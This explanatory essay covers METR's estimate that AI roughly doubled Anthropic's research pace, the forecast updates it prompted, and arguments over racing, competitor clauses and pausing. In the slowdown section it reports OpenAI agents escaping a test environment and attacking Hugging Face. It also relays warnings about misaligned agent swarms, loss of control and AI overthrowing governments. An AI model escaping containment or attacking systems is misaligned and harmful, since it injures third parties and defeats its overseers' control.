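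METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It called the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company was using the survey to argue that risk from automated research was low, so flaws in such surveys don't always favour the same side.

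In the earlier example, even a true twelvefold gain would make overall progress only about 2.2 times as fast, and a threefold gain about 1.4 times as fast. The poll is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but it counts as support only for someone who already trusts the poll.

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does at each of several levels of independence. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder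 to automate than the first 26% was. METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown over the year. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

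Multiplying 2 by 80% would give 1.6, but the 80% applies only to the increase above the old rate. With g for the total pace relative to that rate and s for AI's share of the increase:

AI-attributable pace = 1 + s × (g − 1)

At 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 0.72 of that, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.72. A second method compares today's pace with what it would be without AI. At twice the old rate, other causes contribute 0.2, so the pace without AI would be 1.2, and today's pace is 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times that. Both methods give about 1.7.

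The result depends heavily on the inputs. The next table applies the formula above to several of METR's figures for the total, with AI's share set at 50% or 80%.

| Total pace relative to the old rate | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis choice) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
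| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 1.90 | 2.44 |

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The main estimate is well above that range, but the estimate for all developers would be roughly consistent with his forecast. How surprising METR's report is therefore depends on whether Anthropic's earlier scores are a fair baseline.

### What Anthropic withheld

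METR sent a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where it had relied on redacted material and describe its general type. This material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can't check it, and much of it was ambiguous even to those who saw it.

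Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

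His argument is reasonable for a specific training technique but weaker for summary figures, such as how fast algorithms have improved, because a rival could learn little from them about how to copy the improvement. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the hidden material was of each kind. A government body could review it confidentially, which would allow a second opinion without helping competitors, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report.

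METR's independence also has limits. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but its access depends on the companies it assesses. It disclosed that criticising redactions could affect that access. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Mother Jones reports that critics already doubted that METR could hold Anthropic to account while relying on its cooperation.

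Outside access to the private version of an Anthropic risk report added detail to the company's public account of how much AI is speeding up AI development. In the public version, from August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

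The figure of 1.97 is below 2, but the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. The public wording was misleading mainly because it sounded like a firm upper limit. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document published with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, which could be clearly below 2 or above it.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses accelerated research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

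### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR within five days. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

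The estimate of 1.7 prompted most of this change. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model. The project also considers the speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The group then forecast the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in "research taste", or judgement about which ideas to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
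| Extending the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software progress alone can become self-sustaining | During 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

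The first four methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The full model includes it, which partly explains why it gives the earliest date. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, to match its view of how quickly AI's contribution had grown, the full model gave later dates.

Most of these six methods use METR's estimate, reports from staff, or Anthropic's own ratings of its research, so they are not independent, and one biased source could shift several dates together. The group warns that self-reports may be too optimistic. It also says that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

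A surprising result can also be a sign that the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up like this 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if the true figure were much smaller. The report would then raise the probability of a real speed-up from 4% to 25%, or from 30% to 77% for someone who started out less skeptical. The 4% came from a model that could itself be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways it may have been. But the full model's date of February 2027 assumes the speed-up is real, so anyone who doubts METR's figure should expect a later date.

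Mowshowitz accepts the general direction of the shift but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He also thinks much of the shift should have happened months ago, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described similar progress. On that view, METR's report mattered mainly because it confirmed claims that many people had discounted when the companies made them.

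### Christiano, Cotra and others

Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now gives a one in three chance that within a year developers could have AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. He gave this estimate, which assumes that nobody slows down, in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He says that a hypothetical risk at some future time has become a severe one within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

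Christiano's forecast depends on research continuing to accelerate, the resulting systems becoming far better than people at almost everything, and their developers failing to control them. He considers loss of control quite likely if the first two happen quickly, and believes that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. METR's report mostly concerns the acceleration of research, so a reader could accept its estimate and still disagree with him about control, or about how soon faster research would produce such systems. Christiano stresses that the timing is highly uncertain and argues for a pause in algorithmic progress while developers improve their security.

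Patel objected that revenue growth had slowed while capability was supposedly growing twice as fast. The two measures can diverge for a while, because customers pay for released models and take time to adopt them, whereas METR's estimate includes models used only inside Anthropic. But if capability has been growing that fast, the effect should eventually show in products the public can buy. If revenue growth stays weak after the newest models are released, that would count against METR's estimate, though price competition could also be the cause.

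Cotra, whose January forecast had looked too low within weeks, now says that naively extrapolating from some of the evidence implies extreme superintelligence within a year. She also thinks the public debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, describes a similar shift in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026). He thinks hugely transformative changes may well come within months rather than years.

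Most of the forecasters read the same report within the same two weeks, many of them know each other, and Cotra and Christiano are married, so their revisions do not independently confirm METR's finding. According to Mother Jones, even most people focused on extreme risks still think these are more likely to be a few years away than a few months away.

### Limits of the evidence

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks with gradable results. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that it may not carry over to more complex work. Choosing which question to study, or noticing that an experiment tested the wrong one, is harder to grade. If models improve quickly at implementing ideas but slowly at choosing them, human judgement will become the bottleneck, and the benchmark trend could continue for some time without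 reflecting that limit.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, lists reasons why the true acceleration might instead be higher than estimated: some growth rates had recently increased further, more automation could speed up research again, and the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. But Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, which makes the newest and most important scores the least reliable.

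A 1.7-fold speed-up also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. That depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. A single year's growth rate can't settle this, and the estimates of algorithmic progress that might help are redacted. If the pace stays near twice the old rate through several new models, AI will have given research a large but limited boost. A self-sustaining loop will be much more likely if the pace climbs to three or four times the old rate while computing power grows as before.

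METR assessed only Anthropic. OpenAI's internal data look less dramatic. Naam estimates that the length of task its agents can complete 80% of the time grew slowly from June to October. Unreliable agents could still speed up research if people quickly catch their mistakes, so the two companies' results may be compatible. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project now expects the first superhuman AI researcher before then, although the two definitions differ. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety framework.

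## The developers' case for continuing to build and release

Anthropic and OpenAI warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both keep building stronger models. They have published four main reasons for doing so: AI will bring very large benefits, other developers would build it anyway, a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it, and gradual release lets society learn from each model before the next one arrives. Since 2025, both companies have made their safety rules depend partly on how careful their rivals are.

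### The case in the companies' own documents

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need the largest models. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how risks and safeguards change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from studying them. Anthropic says that paying to use a rival's model isn't enough, because researchers must be able to retrain a model and examine its internal workings.

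Anthropic acknowledged that work motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, so it generally didn't publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research first, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In the same essay, Anthropic said it didn't know whether making advanced AI safe would be easy, hard or impossible. If it proved impossible, the company wrote, nobody should build such systems, and Anthropic's job would be to prove the danger and raise the alarm. Anthropic said it should assume that safety might be impossible until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

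OpenAI similarly says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety research has come from working with its most capable models. It separately defends gradual release, which it calls "iterative deployment". The April 2026 version of its guiding principles says that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", as quoted in Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. On this argument, gradual release lets people find a model's faults and adapt to its effects while the stakes are still fairly low.

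Learning from public releases works if each step is small, faults show up quickly and someone can undo the damage. It works less well when a company keeps its strongest models internal, as Anthropic did with several in 2026, because the public is then learning from models the developer has already surpassed.

Google DeepMind and Meta have made parts of the same case. In its revised February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind says that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In its framework from the same month, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and so gives less weight to dangers that other tools already create. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing models openly is safer than keeping them closed, because more people can inspect them and no single company controls them.

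Much of the developers' case depends on the claim that others would build AI anyway. kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes a passage that describes Anthropic's position as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the front. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026, partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

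### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and warns of a race towards it "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

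The promise follows from the counterfactual argument. If a careful rival is about to succeed, a second project does little except add pressure to rush. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would have to decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. The promise also wouldn't apply if OpenAI believed it was ahead, or if the leading project was reckless. Until the promise takes effect, the Charter supports continuing to build, because it also says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" to influence what happens.

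OpenAI later cited the clause as one of three safeguards against bad incentives. The others were control by a nonprofit that could override for-profit interests, and a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. The company gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI had also cut its mission statement in 2024 to a single sentence that did not mention safety.

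Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. His approach to the danger of a race gives every developer a reason to keep releasing, whereas under the Charter one developer would withdraw.

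OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it hasn't clearly withdrawn the promise. Whether the promise still holds matters more now that some forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. Anyone who shares that forecast could argue that a rival already meets the two-year condition.

### How rivals entered the safety rules

A developer's safety framework sets out which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.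 It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Its conditions are demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The effect on overall risk is also hard to judge. If a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers the help they want, a second unprotected model may seem to add little risk. But the rival may later repair its safeguards, which would leave OpenAI's model as the easier target. When OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties in 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

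Anthropic's change went further because its earlier pledge was stronger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also describe a commitment to pause. Since 2024, however, a footnote had let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

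Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

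In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It wrote that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said that setting easier standards for its future models and claiming to meet them would have undermined the policy's purpose.

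The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
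| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These commitments do not cover the case the companies describe most often, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is close behind. It will also seldom have strong evidence that every competitor is safe. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the rewrite, called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

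Anthropic has since narrowed that gap a little. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases too, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the addition, under which the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, not a commitment, and Anthropic itself described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

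The July version also changed what counts as a highly capable model. In February a model qualified if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The new test is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way likely to bring further acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before is almost exactly at the second threshold. But even if Anthropic decides that the test has been met, the promises to delay apply only in the first two situations in the table.

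### Taking part or abstaining

The companies' reasoning amounts to a comparison between two expected values, one if the developer takes part and one if it abstains. The net value of taking part is:

N = B + L × (c − p)

B is the benefit the world gets only because this developer takes part. L is the loss from a catastrophe. The developer's safety work and the example it sets lower the chance of catastrophe by c, while its effect on the pace of AI raises that chance by p.

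In an invented example, let B be 5 units and L be 1,000. The developer's safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which is worth 20 units. Taking part therefore has a net value of 25 units before counting the developer's effect on the pace of AI development. Now suppose that each month the developer speeds up the arrival of powerful AI raises the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, because others have less time to prepare. Each of those months lowers the net value by 5 units.

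| Months by which the developer speeds up AI | Cost of the faster pace | Net value of taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +25 |
| 3 | 15 | +10 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | −5 |
| 12 | 60 | −35 |

The result changes sign when the delay is five months. If American developers are only a few months apart, one company's departure might delay the frontier by about that much. The delay could be longer, because rivals also work faster to beat that company, or shorter, because its staff and investors would move to other developers. The true result could therefore be positive or negative, even if everyone agrees on the formula.

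Higher stakes can either raise or lower the net value. Increasing L to 2,000 raises it from +10 to +15 at three months but lowers it from −5 to −15 at six months. A company that expects enormous consequences from AI should therefore care most about whether its safety work outweighs its effect on the pace.

If others would build AI anyway, they would also provide most of its benefits. The comparison must therefore count only the benefits and harms that the developer adds. Suppose AI brings 300 units of benefit in all, and rivals would supply 295 of them without this developer. The developer then adds 5. Crediting it with all 300 while counting only its added harm would change the result at six months from −5 to +290.

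Anthropic's effect on the pace was probably smaller when it wrote *Core views*. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. *Core views* says Anthropic has withheld research to avoid speeding up capabilities, but it doesn't promise that the company will stay behind. By November 2026 Anthropic had the top-ranked model on some indexes, so nobody can now ignore its effect on the pace.

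### When every developer makes the same argument

The developers' combined effect can be large even if each can truthfully say that the others would continue if it stopped. In the example, suppose five identical developers each speed up AI by three months while the others continue, so each finds taking part worth +10. If all five stepped back together, nobody would fill the gap, and the delay might be 30 months instead of 5 × 3 = 15. They would give up 5 × 25 = 125 units of benefit and safety work but avoid 150 units of harm. The world is therefore 25 units worse off when all five take part, even though each was right about its own choice.

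If two companies each join the race because each believes the other is less careful, at least one of them is wrong. Anthropic broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, and OpenAI intends to keep its safeguards more protective than a careless rival's.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in 2016 and named it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each estimates separately whether it would do good. Only one of them needs to act, so the most optimistic person decides for all. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone has overestimated the benefits enough to act.

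For example, suppose releasing a model would do 1 unit of net harm, and developers' estimates of its effect are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single developer would wrongly think the release beneficial about 16% of the time. With five developers making independent errors, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 58%, and with ten it is about 82%. Real developers share much of their evidence, so their errors are correlated and the increase would be smaller. But people who think the work too dangerous are less likely to found or join an AI company, so the average developer may be too optimistic.

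Bostrom and his colleagues recommended giving weight to what the rest of the group would decide instead of relying only on one's own estimate. A developer could answer that others have already decided to build advanced AI, so holding back now would prevent nothing. That argument is fair for capabilities that rivals already have, but weaker for a company about to train the most capable model yet, because its choice still determines when everyone else has to deal with that model.

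### Who gains, who bears the risk, and whether anyone did the sum

An expected-value sum adds up gains and losses no matter who they fall on. The companies' investors, staff and customers gain first, while a catastrophe would also harm people who never used the product or agreed to the risk. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. When asked about the best way to make sure AI benefits humanity, 47% named holding the companies legally liable for harm, making it a top choice.

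Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs software for learning, objected in his notes on *Core views* that Anthropic didn't discuss the pressure on its founders, funders and employees to go faster, or how its work would affect other developers. The pressure to go faster could make the company overestimate c and underestimate p in the formula.

Neither *Core views* nor the Charter gives a numerical estimate of net benefit. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular risk reports that explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why, but it doesn't require a numerical estimate. The first report, from the same month, is 104 pages long, with about four on benefits and one on the overall comparison.

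Assessing the risks also depends heavily on judgement. In February Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research mainly on the small staff survey that METR criticised. In August the company raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic had formalised this threat more than the other two in its report, automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

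Anthropic concluded in August that its models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test", according to Webull. The result of such a test can be unclear if a risk is rated only in words, such as "low". Suppose a model's benefit is 5 units, and its expected harm is 1 unit if the risk is 0.1% and 10 units if the risk is 1%. People might call both risks low, but the benefit exceeds the expected harm only when the risk is 0.1%.

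Anthropic's policy at least makes the counterfactual argument harder to use quietly. If the company thinks the risk from the industry's AI systems is high, but justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own systems add little to it, it must compare itself with its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and an independent trust must approve the report if this reasoning plays a major role. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the August report's coverage of both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic adds.

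### What the companies reply

Anthropic's best evidence that being at the frontier helps is its influence on others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first in 2023, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks. Anthropic counts these as successes of its policy, though the timing alone doesn't show how much would have happened without it. Influence can also weaken standards, because companies that copy each other's safeguards may also copy each other's exceptions for competition.

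The companies respond to the objection that every developer can use the same argument by saying that governments should bind all of them at once. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that frontier developers be required to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, disclose incidents and answer to the government. In the November essay, Amodei also calls for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such rules would remove much of the reason for the competitor clauses, at least among developers in countries that adopted the rules.

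Amodei answers the charge of optimism by saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. But the company would make that judgement itself, with a great deal of money at stake. In *Core views*, Anthropic warned that signs of such a situation might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists.

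## The cases for slowing down, for stopping and for keeping full speed

Anthropic and OpenAI have long argued that a careful developer should be at the frontier. By the end of November 2026, the heads of both companies were also asking for limits on frontier AI. Some critics think those limits would barely reduce the danger and want developers to stop training stronger models. President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia are among those who have opposed holding AI back.

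### Slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may need to "buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing all frontier AI development.

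The open letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, without calling for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google also signed, although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for slowing down immediately. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed.

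The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that he said developers might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" against its new abilities.

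In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the time to slow down had come. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, though it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. (A misaligned system pursues goals its makers didn't intend.)

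Amodei writes that researchers would have had little use for extra time in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, which gives researchers something to study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment.

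In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. A slower pace is easier to reconcile with all three. It delays the benefits without forfeiting them, and American companies can give up some of their lead without losing all of it. Amodei also thinks the odds of disaster aren't fixed, because careful training, testing and restraint change them. He therefore thinks it matters how people build AI as well as whether they do.

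According to ABC News, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the extra year or two he wants is longer than that. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, the United States could use up its whole lead and still not gain two years. His plan therefore depends on slowing China too, and he supports both talks with the Chinese government and continued controls on chip exports.

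Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, whereas Amodei focuses on how fast it improves. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

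Altman and Brockman still think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They favour competition among many companies. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that shared standards are essential so that caution doesn't put a company "at a competitive disadvantage". But according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

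*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Altman named no maximum level in his post announcing the proposal, and he called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. If developers can raise the limit whenever they feel more confident, it will restrain them very little. It would restrain them more if someone outside the companies decided when to raise it.

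Mowshowitz raises a deeper objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He finds no explanation of why Amodei believes developers can build advanced AI safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong and stop. Amodei's best answer is that the question can be tested on current models, and that outside evaluators with access to a company's training process can check its claims. But tests may miss the most important failures. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

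### Stopping

The best-known call for a pause, which no leading company followed, came in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. The letter's supporters wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

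Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now call it incredibly urgent to pause AI development or slow it substantially. Ideally, they would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align the superhuman AI researcher they expect in 2027. If it were misaligned and built its successors, people would be in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and maybe the model itself.

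Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones quotes him as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. The magazine calls that timeline an outlier.

Advocates of stopping disagree about how long a halt should last. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, because its researchers think people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei's second essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

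Some people inside the companies have gone further than the July letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

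To explain why slowing down seems inadequate to him, Olle Häggström describes someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, in response to Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable.

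Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six of the 14-day waits Anthropic has promised would add only 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, and six of those would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he thinks would help. Häggström's objection is therefore stronger against Anthropic's promise than against Amodei's proposed law. Both totals assume that each wait delays progress by its full length, but developers could use some of the time to prepare the next model.

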